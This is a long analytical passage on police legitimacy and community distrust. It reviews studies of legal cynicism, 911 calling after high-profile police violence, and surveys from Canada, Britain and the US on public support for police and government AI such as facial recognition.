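| Legality: power follows the rules | Illegitimacy | Police search a set of photographs that the law forbids them to use |
| Justifiability: shared beliefs support the rules | Legitimacy deficit | The law lets police scan a whole crowd, but residents believe police should suspect someone first |
| Consent: people express their agreement | Delegitimation | A town that had voted for cameras votes to remove them |

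The High Court's ruling in Shaun Thompson's case concerned the first condition, legality. As Page explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, the judges had to consider whether London's policy was clear and foreseeable enough to be lawful. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police did worse. Canada's privacy commissioner found in 2021 that the force had broken federal privacy law by using Clearview AI, which matches faces against pictures gathered from the internet.

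Consent is harder to establish, because people obey for many reasons. The sociologist Max Weber would call an order legitimate even if some people accepted it out of self-interest or helplessness. Bottoms and Tankebe object that this leaves no way to tell legitimate authority from "obeyed legality". For example, commuters who walk past a camera to reach the station are obeying without having agreed to it.

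Bottoms and Tankebe also think researchers have paid too much attention to the public's half of the relationship. They see legitimacy as a dialogue that an authority can't settle once and for all. Those in power claim a right to rule, their audiences respond, and those in power may adjust the claim and make it again. An authority also has several audiences. Shopkeepers may welcome a camera that teenagers on the same street resent, and prison staff face a similar problem when prisoners and the general public want different things.

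Some policing researchers have begun to apply this idea, together with the four parts of procedural justice, to face recognition. They treat a force's decision to adopt the technology as a claim to new power that residents should be able to answer. The force should be prepared to change the watchlist, narrow the permitted uses or give up the cameras in response, and the exchange should continue once the cameras are running. Whether any of this would raise legitimacy remains largely untested.

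The timing of consultation matters a good deal. If a police force holds a public meeting after signing the contract, when it can no longer change anything, residents are in the same position as the students who commented on a final decision. Even a sincere dialogue can produce terms that favor the loudest group at another's expense, so agreement is some evidence that a use of power is justified but does not prove it.

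### A test of warrant

These arguments all concern whether the things that win people's trust depend on how the system really behaves. This suggests that a system's conduct is a good reason for trust to the extent that a fair system would behave that way and an unfair one would not.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a benefits scoring system is fair. She receives a polite letter explaining her score. If fair and unfair systems send such letters equally often, the letter should not change her estimate. Then she learns that the agency publishes a record of the errors it has reversed. If 60% of fair systems have such a record and only 20% of unfair ones do, a fair system is three times as likely as an unfair one to have one.

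Out of 100 systems like this one, she would expect 20 to be fair and 80 unfair. Twelve of the fair ones would have a published record, and so would 16 of the unfair ones. Of the 28 with a record, 12 are fair, which is about 43%. The same sum can be written with odds. She starts at odds of 1 to 4 that the system is fair, and multiplying by three gives 3 to 4, or 3/7. (This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence.)

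| What she observes | Chance if fair | Chance if unfair | Her new estimate that the system is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite explanation | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| A published record of reversed errors | 60% | 20% | 43% |
| No such record | 40% | 80% | 11% |
| A record, once unfair agencies have learned to copy the practice | 60% | 50% | 23% |

A neighbour who started at 60% would move to about 82% on seeing the original record. The record raises both people's estimates, but bringing them close together would take more evidence. A second piece of evidence, also three times as likely to come from a fair system, would take the first woman to 69% if it was independent of the first. Two reports by the same press office would not count as two pieces.

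If fair agencies usually publish their errors, an agency that doesn't should lose some trust, as the third row shows. The last row shows how a published record can become weaker evidence. An unfair agency can publish a few flattering reversals and leave out the rest, and once many do so, the record is little better as evidence than the letter. The record would be harder to fake if an outside auditor chose which cases to review and claimants could check their own cases against the published figures.

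### Where the test falls short

The percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because nobody has a list of fair and unfair systems from which to count how many of each publish their errors. In practice, people have to judge how hard it would be for a bad agency to imitate a good one, and they may reasonably disagree.

They also have to decide what "fair" means. Jacovi and colleagues note that researchers have several formal measures of fairness, such as equal error rates and equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, and no system can satisfy all of them. A record that supports trust in one kind of fairness may not be evidence of another. Reversed errors, for instance, show that an agency corrects some mistakes, but not whether it investigates every neighbourhood equally.

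Whether to rely on a system depends on the stakes as well as the probability that it is fair. A 43% chance of fairness might be enough for a chatbot that gives library opening times, but not for software that can stop the benefits that pay someone's rent. But many people have no choice about relying on a public system. Purves and Davis point out that citizens depend on the police and courts whether or not they trust them, because they have no feasible alternative.

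The test also does not measure everything that officials owe people. The woman was entitled to the polite explanation even though it left her estimate at 20%. An agency that stopped being courteous because courtesy provided no evidence would have misunderstood why it should be courteous.

The most serious gap in judging a system by its procedures is that a fair procedure can serve an unjust law. Suppose a city bans sleeping in cars and enforces the ban with number-plate readers. The readers are accurate, police use them equally in every district, an auditor publishes all the errors, and officers listen to each driver before issuing a fine. A family with nowhere else to sleep would have excellent evidence that the system was fair, but still have good reason to deny that the city was entitled to fine them.

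## Observational studies of distrust in police and law

Researchers compare places that already differ in how they have been policed, or one city before and after a scandal, because they cannot assign bad policing to neighbourhoods at random. Some ask residents what they think of the police, while others look at behaviour, such as whether residents report crimes.

### Race and neighbourhood in Chicago

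In the 1995 survey, Black residents of Chicago were more cynical about the law than white residents. But a fifth of Black residents lived in neighbourhoods where the poverty rate was above 40%, compared with under 1% of white residents. Sampson and Bartusch wanted to know how much of the racial difference in cynicism came from differences between neighbourhoods.

They first estimated the gap between Black and white respondents who were alike in age, sex, income, education and other personal characteristics. They then also adjusted for the neighbourhood, mainly with an index of "concentrated disadvantage" built from poverty, unemployment, public assistance and similar census figures. For satisfaction with the police, they adjusted for violent crime as well.

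| Scale | Black–white gap, adjusted for personal characteristics | Gap after also adjusting for the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cynicism | 0.060 higher | 0.022 higher |
| Satisfaction with the police | 0.156 lower | 0.016 lower |

Neither gap in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Sampson and Bartusch conclude that Black residents seemed more cynical because they were more likely to live in disadvantaged places. Adding violent crime to the analysis of cynicism did not change the effect of disadvantage, so violent crime does not explain that effect.

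The result is more convincing for satisfaction with the police than for cynicism. The original gap in cynicism was small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores are spread). Given the standard error, the remaining gap could plausibly be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.06, which includes the original gap. For satisfaction with the police, the plausible range stops well short of the original gap.

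The index also gives some weight to the percentage of Black residents in a neighbourhood, so adjusting for the index removes part of the racial difference by construction. Hardly any white people lived in the poorest neighbourhoods, so the model can only estimate how cynical they would have been there by extrapolating. For a question about history, the study's largest gap is that it did not measure what the police had done in each place. Disadvantage may be a proxy for years of bad policing or something else that poor neighbourhoods share.

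Neighbours also disagreed with each other a good deal. Differences between neighbourhoods accounted for only about 6% of the variation in cynicism and about 15% of the variation in satisfaction with the police. Sampson and Bartusch point out that neighbourhoods can differ considerably even when such percentages are small, but a neighbourhood's average is a poor guide to what any one resident thinks.

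A more recent study of crime hot spots in Baltimore, *Do White and Black People Truly View the Police Differently?*, argues by contrast that people's circumstances and surroundings do not fully explain why Black and white residents rate the fairness of the police differently. It suggests that Black Americans' collective memory of injustice plays a part. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because the Chicago questions were mostly about whether the police did their job well. Neighbours can see that for themselves, while judgements of fairness may depend more on what people have heard from parents and grandparents.

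### Cynicism and homicide that stayed high

Homicide fell steeply in Chicago during the 1990s, but it fell little in some neighbourhoods. In Bronzeville, a historically Black area that was becoming more prosperous, crime remained high. Kirk and Papachristos attribute this partly to legal cynicism.

They compared homicide rates in 1991–93 with those in 2000–02 and calculated the change they expected in each neighbourhood's rate, given its earlier violence and the changes in its population and poverty. Homicide tended to be higher than expected where residents had been more cynical in the 1994–95 survey. Cynicism predicted both gang and non-gang killings. Residents' approval of violence was unrelated to the homicide rate, so a local culture that admires violence doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

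Cynicism was also correlated with earlier homicide (0.49, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and victims of violent crime were much more cynical than other residents. But when Kirk and Papachristos adjusted for homicide in 1991–93, the link between cynicism and homicide in 1996–98 hardly changed.

Cynicism may contribute to homicide by making people less willing to confront troublemakers, because they doubt that the police will back them up. Kirk and Papachristos found less cynicism where neighbours trusted each other and were willing to step in to keep order, which sociologists call collective efficacy (correlation −0.69). The link between cynicism and homicide weakened once the study took collective efficacy into account, which fits this explanation. The same result would also fit the reverse, in which neighbours who cooperate well make the police more effective and therefore more popular.

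The study has two weaknesses. First, the survey took place after the first homicide period, so a rise in violence in 1994 could have made residents more cynical and also continued into later years. Second, if the residents who scored as cynical were right about their local police, poor policing could have kept homicide high regardless of residents' attitudes, and a campaign to improve the image of the police would not have prevented any deaths.

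### The dispute over Milwaukee's emergency calls

What people say about the police can be a poor guide to whether they will call them. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) cites a survey in which 93% of Black respondents and 90% of white respondents said they would report a burglary. Only 35% of the Black respondents expected the police to take the complaint seriously, compared with 60% of the white respondents. The study therefore used records of calls to 911, the American emergency number, in Milwaukee, Wisconsin.

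In October 2004 a group of mostly off-duty Milwaukee police officers accused Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, of stealing a police badge at a party. They beat him so badly that the doctor who admitted him to hospital took photographs, because his injuries were too extensive to describe in writing. The public learned of it on 6 February 2005, when the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* put one of the photographs on its front page and reported that nobody had been arrested. 911 calls from Black neighbourhoods had not changed in the weeks after the beating, so Desmond and colleagues measured the public's reaction from the date of the newspaper story.

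They used an interrupted time series, which works like this:

1. They counted the crime-related calls each week from 596 small areas with about 1,000 residents each.
2. They fitted a straight trend to the weeks before the story and extended it forwards, as an estimate of what would have happened without the story.
3. They fitted a second trend to the weeks after the story, which could curve, so that calls could fall and then recover.
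4. They added up the difference between the two, after adjusting for the month, recorded crime and the lasting characteristics of each area.

Desmond and colleagues estimated that residents made 22,200 fewer calls in the following year than they otherwise would have. Residents made about 110,000 crime-related calls in that time. Black neighbourhoods accounted for 56% of the missing calls, and call volumes there took longer to return to normal than in white neighbourhoods. People had not stopped using 911 altogether, since calls about car accidents, which have little to do with trust in the police, went up.

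They then examined three other cases. Calls fell after the local press reported that an officer had broken the eye socket of Danyall Simpson, a Black teenager in Milwaukee, and after police in New York killed Sean Bell. But calls rose after a transit officer killed Oscar Grant in California.

*Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (Zoorob 2020) found that the main result depended on a single unusual week, the 47th and last after the Jude story. Without that week, the same analysis showed no statistically significant effect on crime calls overall or on calls about violence. One week can matter this much because fewer neighbouring points constrain a fitted curve at its ends than in its middle. In an ordinary fit of a simple curve to 47 evenly spaced weeks, the last week has about four times as much influence on the curve as a week in the middle. Zoorob also tried methods that rely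 less on distant weeks and found no decline in Black neighbourhoods, white neighbourhoods or the city as a whole. A plain graph of the calls was flat around the date of the story.

Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020), in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, dropped the outlier Zoorob had found. They accepted that the number of calls had stayed roughly flat, but argued that it should have risen because the story appeared in February, when crime is at its lowest, and recorded crime rose as the weather warmed. If a hypothetical city went from 100 to 120 crimes a week and still got 300 calls, calls per crime would fall from 3 to 2.5. When the three researchers adjusted for weekly temperature, they again found a significant decline, but calls returned to expected levels within a few months instead of after more than a year.

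The two sides mostly agree on how many calls people made but disagree on how many they would have made if the newspaper had never run the story. The point about spring is reasonable, but the original analysis already adjusted for the month and for recorded crime, and the adjustment for temperature came only after the first result had failed. An effect that appears under some sensible methods and disappears under others deserves modest confidence at best. The figure of 22,200 should not be used, because it came from the analysis that included the bad week.

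Desmond and colleagues had also reported that Milwaukee had 87 homicides in the six months from March 2005, 32% more than in the same months of other years. That comparison uses only totals, and many things can change a city's homicide rate in one summer. Zoorob concluded that the evidence does not support the theory that stories about police brutality lead to more murders.

### Calls and gunshots after the murder of George Floyd

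The Milwaukee dispute was hard to settle because nobody knew how much crime had occurred. Police crime figures depend heavily on the public's reports, so recorded crime tends to fall when people stop calling. In *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence*, Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2023) avoided relying on calls to measure crime by using the networks of microphones that many American cities have installed to detect and locate gunfire.

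The data cover 12.1 million emergency calls and 55,523 detected gunshots in 13 cities in 2020. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May, the number of calls per gunshot fell by about half and stayed low for the rest of the year. It fell in neighbourhoods with Black, Hispanic and white majorities. The ratio did not recover when a jury convicted the officer in April 2021, so punishing one offender, even very publicly, may do little to bring callers back.

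The ratio of calls to detected gunshots would have halved even if people had made as many calls as before, because detected gunshots more than doubled in the weeks after the murder. The fall by half is therefore less dramatic than it sounds. The cities received more than 200 calls for every detected shot, so nearly all the calls were about something else, and there is no reason to expect calls about burglaries and noisy neighbours to double along with gunfire.

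Two of Ang and colleagues' other results are more informative. Total calls dropped by nearly 25% in the weeks after the murder, although they had been rising as the first pandemic restrictions eased. Calls about gunfire fell by about a fifth relative to the number of detected shots. They rose during the first four weeks of protest and fell quickly afterwards.

Microphones can mistake fireworks and backfiring cars for gunshots, and there were many fireworks in the summer of 2020. Ang and colleagues left out the Fourth of July and the New Year holiday. They also repeated the analysis using deaths and injuries from shootings instead of detected shots, and again found a large fall. These checks address most of the worry about the microphones, but not the problem that most calls have nothing to do with guns.

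The police might also have reacted by doing less, which could have discouraged people from calling. Response times barely changed in the three cities that had data on them.

Ang and colleagues also used a national survey that asks victims of crime whether they told the police and, if not, why. The share of incidents that victims left unreported mainly because of their view of the police rose by 1.5 percentage points after the murder, from a typical level of about 8%. There was no such rise among victims who considered the matter private or minor. This is the study's most direct evidence that distrust kept people from calling, and it suggests a much smaller effect than the calls per gunshot do. Victims who cited their view of the police include both those who feared harassment or bias and those who thought the police would not bother or would be ineffective. The 2023 draft attributed the change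 to "fear of police harassment", while the published 2025 version refers more accurately to mistrust.

Ang and colleagues found a similar fall in two cities after an officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, but none across their cities after five killings that attracted far fewer internet searches than Floyd's. Local effects may be too small to show up in city totals. Mikdash and Zaiour (2023) compared blocks exposed to a police shooting with blocks that were not. According to Ang and colleagues, this work found that police shootings in Minneapolis reduced the reporting of nearby gunfire by 1–2%. Mikdash and Zaiour found no sign that the police had become less active on the exposed blocks.

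If a community's history makes it react more strongly to a new scandal, calls to the police should have fallen more in Black neighbourhoods than in white ones. The original Milwaukee study reported roughly that pattern, but Zoorob found no decline in either. After Floyd's murder, calls fell at least as much in white neighbourhoods as in Black ones. Perhaps the video was shocking enough to override differences in what people already believed. The evidence that some communities start out more distrustful is much stronger than the evidence that they react more sharply to bad news.

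### Too much policing and too little

Residents who have stopped calling the police may fear what officers will do when they arrive, doubt that they will come, or both. The unpunished crimes that Kirk and Matsuda set out to explain give residents a reason for doubt. Because of these crimes, the chance of arrest for a crime can also be lower in places with more minority residents, even if the police stop more innocent people there.

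In a survey by Jackson and colleagues, people who saw Black communities as both over-policed and under-policed tended to question police legitimacy. This suggests that holding both views may matter in its own right. The standard theory already covers how officers treat people, whether they share their resources fairly among groups and whether they respect the limits of their authority. Jackson and colleagues conclude that systemic racism may have damaged legitimacy in a way that "transcended" these factors.

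On this view, two people could agree that officers are polite and unbiased in the encounters they know about, yet disagree about whether the police deserve to be obeyed, because one of them thinks the police as an institution neglect and harass Black communities. White respondents showed the same pattern. They would mostly have known about such treatment only from other people or the news, which fits the idea that vicarious experience matters.

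The survey measured beliefs about policing, not policing itself. Someone who had already turned against the police might agree with any criticism of them, including one they had not thought about before. The survey also used a quota sample, which researchers fill until it matches the population on chosen characteristics. People who volunteer for such surveys may hold stronger views than people who don't. A survey that followed the same people for several years could show whether beliefs about over-policing and under-policing change before perceived legitimacy does.

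### Avoiding institutions that keep records

People who distrust the police may also avoid institutions that could share information about them with the police. Sarah Brayne (2014), in *Surveillance and System Avoidance*, tested this using two American surveys, of 15,170 and 8,894 people, that followed participants from youth into adulthood. Those who had been stopped by police, arrested, convicted or imprisoned were less likely to deal with hospitals, banks, formal employers and schools, all of which keep records that could help the authorities find someone.

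People with a police record often have less money and worse job prospects, which could also explain why they have no bank account or see a doctor less. To address this, Brayne looked at institutions that keep few formal records. People who had been in contact with the criminal justice system were no less likely than others to take part in religious or civic groups, so they had not withdrawn from public life in general. The comparison is clever but not conclusive, because churches, unlike hospitals, don't bill people, so lack of money could still explain the difference.

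Of these studies, Brayne's is the most relevant to the state's use of AI. If a benefits office linked its files with police, tax and medical records so that software could look for fraud, people could have a new reason to avoid clinics. That would fit the reach prediction, in which people fear software because it lets the same authorities see more of their lives. But Brayne did not ask what participants knew about databases, and people who avoid a hospital may be worried about its computer records, its security guards or the cost.

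None of the other studies included questions about software either, so we cannot use them to choose between inheritance, relief and reach, which all start from a community that already distrusts the police. Comparing similar towns before and after one of them installed such software would help.

Distrust can still affect such software by changing the data it learns from. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 burglaries a year, but residents report 60 in the first and 40 in the second because fewer people there expect the police to help. A crime-prediction program trained on those reports would predict a third fewer burglaries in the second neighbourhood and recommend fewer patrols there, which would give its residents even less reason to call the police.

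## Surveys comparing communities' views of police and government AI

Since 2024, several large surveys have asked people directly about the software that police forces and benefits offices use. Black and Indigenous Canadians give very different answers about police software, which suggests that the communities with the worst experience of the police do not always trust that software least.

### A divided result in Canada

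Samuels-Wortley, Wortley and Blair (2026), in *Divergent Perspectives*, surveyed 2,014 adults online in May 2025, including extra Black and Indigenous respondents to compare these groups with others. They cite earlier research showing that both groups trust the police far less than white Canadians do, and that police in several cities stop Black and Indigenous drivers far more often than their share of the population would suggest. Police also helped remove Indigenous children to residential schools, and for decades responded inadequately when Indigenous women went missing or were murdered.

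| Share of respondents who... | Black (193 people) | Indigenous (164) | South Asian (90) | White (1,323) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support police use of AI | 60% | 29% | 62% | 46% |
| Think it will make communities safer | 66% | 43% | 66% | 52% |
| Are confident that police use it transparently and ethically | 34% | 19% | 42% | 23% |
| Are concerned or very concerned about predicting which individuals will offend | 51% | 48% | 47% | 39% |
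| Are concerned or very concerned that AI may unfairly target minorities | 51% | 60% | 53% | 45% |
| Are concerned or very concerned that police may reuse personal data for other purposes | 45% | 58% | 62% | 53% |
| Rate police transparency and ethical use as very important | 45% | 46% | 44% | 53% |

About 27% of Indigenous respondents opposed police AI, while more (37%) neither supported nor opposed it. Black respondents were the most likely to say they had heard "a lot" about police AI (24%, compared with 5% of Indigenous and white respondents), so a lack of information is unlikely to explain their support.

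Many people both supported the technology and worried about it. If 60% of Black respondents supported police AI and 51% were concerned or very concerned about predicting individual offending, at least 11% must have done both. Including those who were "somewhat concerned" raises the minimum to about 31%. These views are compatible, because someone can want police to use software to search hours of camera footage but not to list the neighbours most likely to commit a crime.

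With groups this small, the margin of error is about 7 points for Black respondents and 8 for Indigenous respondents. The 14-point gap in support between Black and white respondents could plausibly be from 6 to 21 points, so it is probably real. The difference between Black and Indigenous respondents on predicting individual offending could easily be due to chance. These margins assume a random sample, but an online survey may miss people in remote Indigenous communities with poor internet connections.

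The published analysis compares answers by racial group without adjusting for age, income, region or contact with the police. Black Canadians are younger on average than white Canadians, for example, so age could be hiding part of the difference or exaggerating it. Samuels-Wortley and colleagues also asked respondents about their experiences with the police and their trust in them, but are keeping that analysis for a later report. For now, it is unclear whether most of the Black respondents who support police AI have been stopped by the police.

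### Where the interpretation goes beyond the tables

Some of the statements in *Divergent Perspectives* don't match its figures. It describes Black and Indigenous respondents as "among the least convinced" that AI will improve safety or save money. That is true of Indigenous respondents on safety, but Black respondents were more optimistic than white respondents on both. It also says in its summary that both groups were consistently more worried than others about the misuse of personal data. In its figures, Black respondents were less worried about this than white respondents. Differences between racial groups in concern about violations of human rights and privacy were small enough to be due to chance.

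The report also suggests that the views of Black, Indigenous and South Asian respondents diverge further from those of other groups as police AI becomes more targeted at individuals. The tables show little sign of this for the two groups it focuses on:

| Use of AI | Black respondents concerned or very concerned | Indigenous | White | Black–white gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automating routine tasks such as report writing | 36% | 36% | 26% | 10 points |
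| Monitoring public spaces | 37% | 33% | 28% | 9 points |
| Finding patterns in data, as with number-plate readers | 38% | 32% | 24% | 13 points |
| Predicting where crime will occur | 39% | 32% | 27% | 12 points |
| Predicting who will offend | 51% | 48% | 39% | 13 points |

All groups worry more about AI that predicts who will offend than about AI that writes reports, but the gap between Black and white respondents hardly changes from one use to another. The gap between Indigenous and white respondents is widest for report writing, though the margins of error are too large to conclude much from this.

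Samuels-Wortley and colleagues recommend banning software that predicts individual offending. There are good arguments for a ban, but the survey measured how concerned people were, not whether they wanted a ban, and 27% of all respondents were only "somewhat concerned".

Their explanations of the differences are also mostly untested, as they partly acknowledge. They suggest that Black respondents may hope AI will make police encounters more consistent and accountable. But the question that Black respondents answered so optimistically was about safety. People who feel that the police neglect their neighbourhood might welcome anything that could help catch more burglars, without expecting it to restrain officers.

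### London's cameras and a scandal about its officers

Ben Bradford and colleagues reported in 2020 that Londoners who trusted the police and saw them as legitimate were more likely to accept live face recognition. Later figures from MOPAC, the London mayor's office for policing and crime, show the same pattern. In late 2022, 80% of Londoners supported using the technology to identify serious criminals, including 87% of Asian Londoners, 75% of Black Londoners and 72% of those of mixed ethnicity. People who did not think they could trust the Metropolitan Police were about 25 points less likely to support it, a much larger gap than any between ethnic groups. Among the groups MOPAC listed, LGBT+ Londoners were the least supportive, at 58%.

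More recent figures allow a rough test of inheritance, under which a scandal about officers should lower trust in their software. In October 2025 the BBC broadcast an investigation into officers' behaviour at Charing Cross police station. According to MOPAC (2026), weekly trust in the force fell from between 70% and 75% to about 65% and stayed low for around 12 weeks. MOPAC's *Public Voice Performance Overview* reports that support for using live face recognition to identify violent criminals averaged 77% over the 12 months to June 2026, down 7 points from the year before. Trust in the force fell 4 points over the same period.

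This is consistent with inheritance, but the force was also extending its use of the cameras, and Shaun Thompson's court case brought them into the news. Two yearly averages can't separate these causes. Comparing weekly figures on support for the cameras with the weekly figures on trust would be much more informative.

The Metropolitan Police treats public support as an endorsement of live facial recognition (LFR). Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* relays the force's finding that a majority in every borough and demographic group supports the cameras. In June 2026 the head of the force, Sir Mark Rowley, put support at around 80% and said this reflected "a simple truth: it works", according to the force's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*.

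Few Londoners know how well the cameras work, so their support isn't evidence that the cameras work well. Some of that support may also rest on a mistake about the law. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, based on a survey of more than 2,000 adults conducted with the civil liberties group Liberty in June 2025, found significant gaps in public awareness of how little regulation applies. If people accept the cameras because they believe strict rules exist when they don't, their trust is unwarranted even if the police use the cameras well.

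### How closely support follows trust

The most detailed British figures come from the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, surveyed 3,920 people in England and Wales in January 2025, using a panel recruited by random sampling. Overall, 64% supported police use of face recognition and 11% opposed it. Support fell steeply with trust in the police:

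| Trust in the police | Support police use of face recognition |
|---|---|
| Completely | 81% |
| Somewhat | 72% |
| Not very much | 46% |
| Not at all | 30% |

Even among people who did not trust the police at all, only 39% opposed the cameras, and nearly a third took neither side. Trust in the police matters, but it doesn't fully determine what people think of the cameras.

Black respondents were more likely than others to oppose face recognition, and white respondents were more likely to support it. Members of ethnic minorities were also more likely to say they would avoid, or consider avoiding, an area where live face recognition was in use. Across the whole sample, 4% said they would avoid such an area completely and another 17% would consider avoiding it or spending less time there. This resembles the avoidance of record-keeping institutions that Sarah Brayne found among Americans who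 had been in trouble with the law, although fewer people may avoid an area in practice than say they would.

Respondents' support also depended on where the cameras would be used. About 45% thought live face recognition was always acceptable in high-crime areas, compared with 14% for low-crime areas. Only 37% thought residential streets were a suitable place for it. The published results don't show whether people who live in high-crime areas agree. The cameras could therefore have majority support nationally from people who would rarely pass them, even if the smaller number who would pass them every day objected.

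American evidence also links greater support for police AI to greater confidence in the police. Guler, Kula and Boke, in *Predictors of public support for AI in policing*, analysed survey answers from 583 people in three northeastern states using structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships between answers at once. The link held after the model allowed for people's knowledge of AI, their views on police funding and their demographic characteristics. People's feelings about AI also predicted their support, but their beliefs about it did not.

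All these surveys measured trust and support at the same time, so they can't show whether trust in the police leads people to accept the software or whether people who are comfortable with authority in general approve of both. Some people also support the technology without saying they trust the police to use it. Policing Insight reports that in a January 2026 survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales, almost 80% were comfortable with police using face recognition to look for people on watchlists, but only about 55% trusted the police to use it.

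### Neutrality, voice and respect

Surveys can also test which parts of procedural justice matter for police AI. The PromptPlay newsletter *When people decide whether AI should police us* describes a study in which people supported police AI more if they expected it to be neutral, expected citizens to have a voice in its use and considered its decisions trustworthy. Expectations about dignity and respect made no significant difference. Knowing more about AI increased support only when it made people think the AI would be fair.

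This would make sense if people see AI as a tool. A driver may resent a rude officer, but few people expect a number-plate reader to be polite. It also fits the group-value model, since people may not expect a machine to have an opinion about whether they belong.

Police courtesy may still matter despite this result. Thompson's account of his stop at London Bridge is largely about what officers did after the software raised an alert, which a survey question about AI in general could easily miss. The newsletter also omits the researchers' names and the sample size, so the finding deserves less weight than the Home Office's or Guler and colleagues' until other surveys repeat it. Guler and colleagues did find that knowledge of AI predicted support, but knowledge may increase support by leading people to expect fairer treatment, and their model did not include expectations of fairness.

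The clearest British evidence on why people are uncomfortable with police face recognition comes from *Understanding the UK public's views and experiences of biometric technologies*, Revealing Reality's report on a survey of 3,216 people for the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The study also included focus groups, one of them with people who had experience of the criminal justice system. In the survey, the strongest predictors of discomfort were concerns about civil liberties, privacy and excessive police reliance on the technology.

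About half of the respondents (49%) believed that face recognition may work less well for some demographic groups. The Home Office survey instead asked people to choose their concerns from a list, and only 20% picked possible bias. Many people may think the technology is biased without expecting it to harm them, which is a good reason to report each group's answers separately.

### Benefits offices and people on low incomes

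Far fewer people have opinions about AI in benefits offices, largely because few have heard of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents conducted with the Alan Turing Institute, found that 90% had heard of police face recognition but only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits. When asked about it, 59% said they were concerned, up from 44% two years earlier.

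People on lower incomes were more likely than richer people to think that the concerns outweighed the benefits, even after the researchers adjusted for other demographic characteristics. The pattern held across the technologies in the survey, which also included driverless cars and care robots, so it may have more to do with who expects to gain from new technology than with poorer people's experience of benefits offices.

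The form of a question matters a great deal when comparing ethnic groups. In the same survey, 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about police face recognition, compared with 39% of the public. Yet in MOPAC's 2022 figures, Asian Londoners supported live face recognition more than any other group. London differs from the rest of the country, and "Asian" covers many communities. People can also support a technology that worries them, as they did in Canada.

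### The safeguards people ask for

Most people want rules for public AI, whatever they think of the AI itself. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. Procedures for appealing against an AI's decision would reassure 65%, and information on how it reached the decision would reassure 61%. Sheffield Hallam University's *National consultation reveals public support for AI in policing* (2025) reports that over 60% of 10,114 people across the UK favoured police AI, and that there was also a clear demand for oversight.

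The Police Foundation's *Polling Headlines* (2026) found that 56% of Londoners wanted police AI only to assist officers, with important decisions left to humans. Another 19% would let the police use it extensively, including for operational decisions, and 6% would ban it. Support also depended on how specific the question was. Only 33% supported police AI "generally", but at least 60% supported almost every specific use the pollsters described. Exceptions again included predicting which individuals will offend.

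White Canadians were the most likely to rate four of the five safeguards in the Canadian survey very important. The exception was public input into how police use AI, which 35% of Indigenous, 34% of white and 28% of Black respondents rated very important. Samuels-Wortley and colleagues suggest that white respondents take transparency for granted, while Black and Indigenous respondents have rarely experienced it. This is possible, but the survey didn't measure it. The differences are also modest. For example, 72% of Black, 71% of Indigenous and 78% of white respondents rated police transparency and ethical use important or very important.

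Public input was the least popular of the five safeguards overall, which seems to conflict with the finding that voice predicts support. People may care more about being able to challenge a decision about themselves than about attending a meeting on police technology, and they may also doubt that anyone would listen.

It is easy to tell a pollster that a safeguard is important, and almost nobody favours secret, unregulated police software. These answers record what people say would reassure them, not whether a published policy or a right of appeal would change anyone's mind, let alone prevent mistakes. For example, 56% of Londoners want humans to make the important decisions, but an officer who approved every alert would technically meet that condition without catching any errors.

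### Which prediction fits best

The evidence for inheritance, the idea that trust in an institution carries over to its AI, is strongest at the level of individuals. In Britain and the United States, people who trust the police more are more willing to let them use AI. The pattern doesn't hold between groups in Canada, where Black people trust the police less than white people do but support police AI more.

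The two findings can both be true. Suppose 40% of group A trusts the police, and police AI has the support of 80% of those who trust them and 50% of those who don't. Overall support is then 62%. Suppose also that 60% of group B trusts the police, but police AI has the support of only 60% of those who trust them and 30% of those who don't. Overall support is then 48%. In each group, support is 30 points higher among people who trust the police, yet the less trusting group is more supportive overall. Something other than trust must be making people in group A more supportive.

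That something could be relief, a wish for better protection or greater familiarity with AI. Relief would be a more convincing explanation if Black Canadians were especially keen on software that takes decisions away from officers, but none of the five uses in the survey clearly does this. Half of the Black respondents were also concerned that AI would unfairly target minorities, which suggests that many do not see it as an escape from biased policing.

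Reach explains why the public as a whole worries more about predicting offenders than about automating paperwork. It also predicts that the gap between communities with a bad history and others will be wider for software that watches people or singles them out. In Canada, Black respondents were about 10 points more worried than white respondents whether the AI wrote reports or monitored the street, so there was little sign that the gap depended on what the AI did. In Britain, minorities were readier than others to avoid streets with cameras, which fits reach better but could equally reflect distrust of the officers standing beside the cameras.

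None of these surveys measures the algorithm penalty, because respondents did not rate the same decision made by an officer and by a machine. Randomised experiments can measure it. The published results also provide very little evidence about personal history, since none compares people the police have stopped with people they have not.

### Why "minority distrust" is too coarse

In the Canadian survey, Black and South Asian respondents were the groups most supportive of police AI, and even Indigenous respondents were more often undecided than opposed. These results don't support a general claim that minorities in Canada distrust police AI.

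The phrase also hides which part of policing people distrust. MOPAC interviews more than 19,000 Londoners a year in their homes, and its results for Black Londoners in the year to March 2026 vary a great deal from one question to the next:

| Opinion of the police | All Londoners | Black Londoners | White British Londoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do a good job in the local area | 45% | 47% | 40% |
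| The Metropolitan Police is an organisation I can trust | 71% | 63% | 69% |
| They treat everyone fairly | 64% | 59% | 60% |
| They use stop and search fairly | 57% | 40% | 59% |

Black Londoners rated their local police slightly better than white British Londoners did, but were far less likely to think officers use stop and search fairly. Live face recognition leads to stops, so their answers about stop and search may be the most relevant to how they see the cameras.

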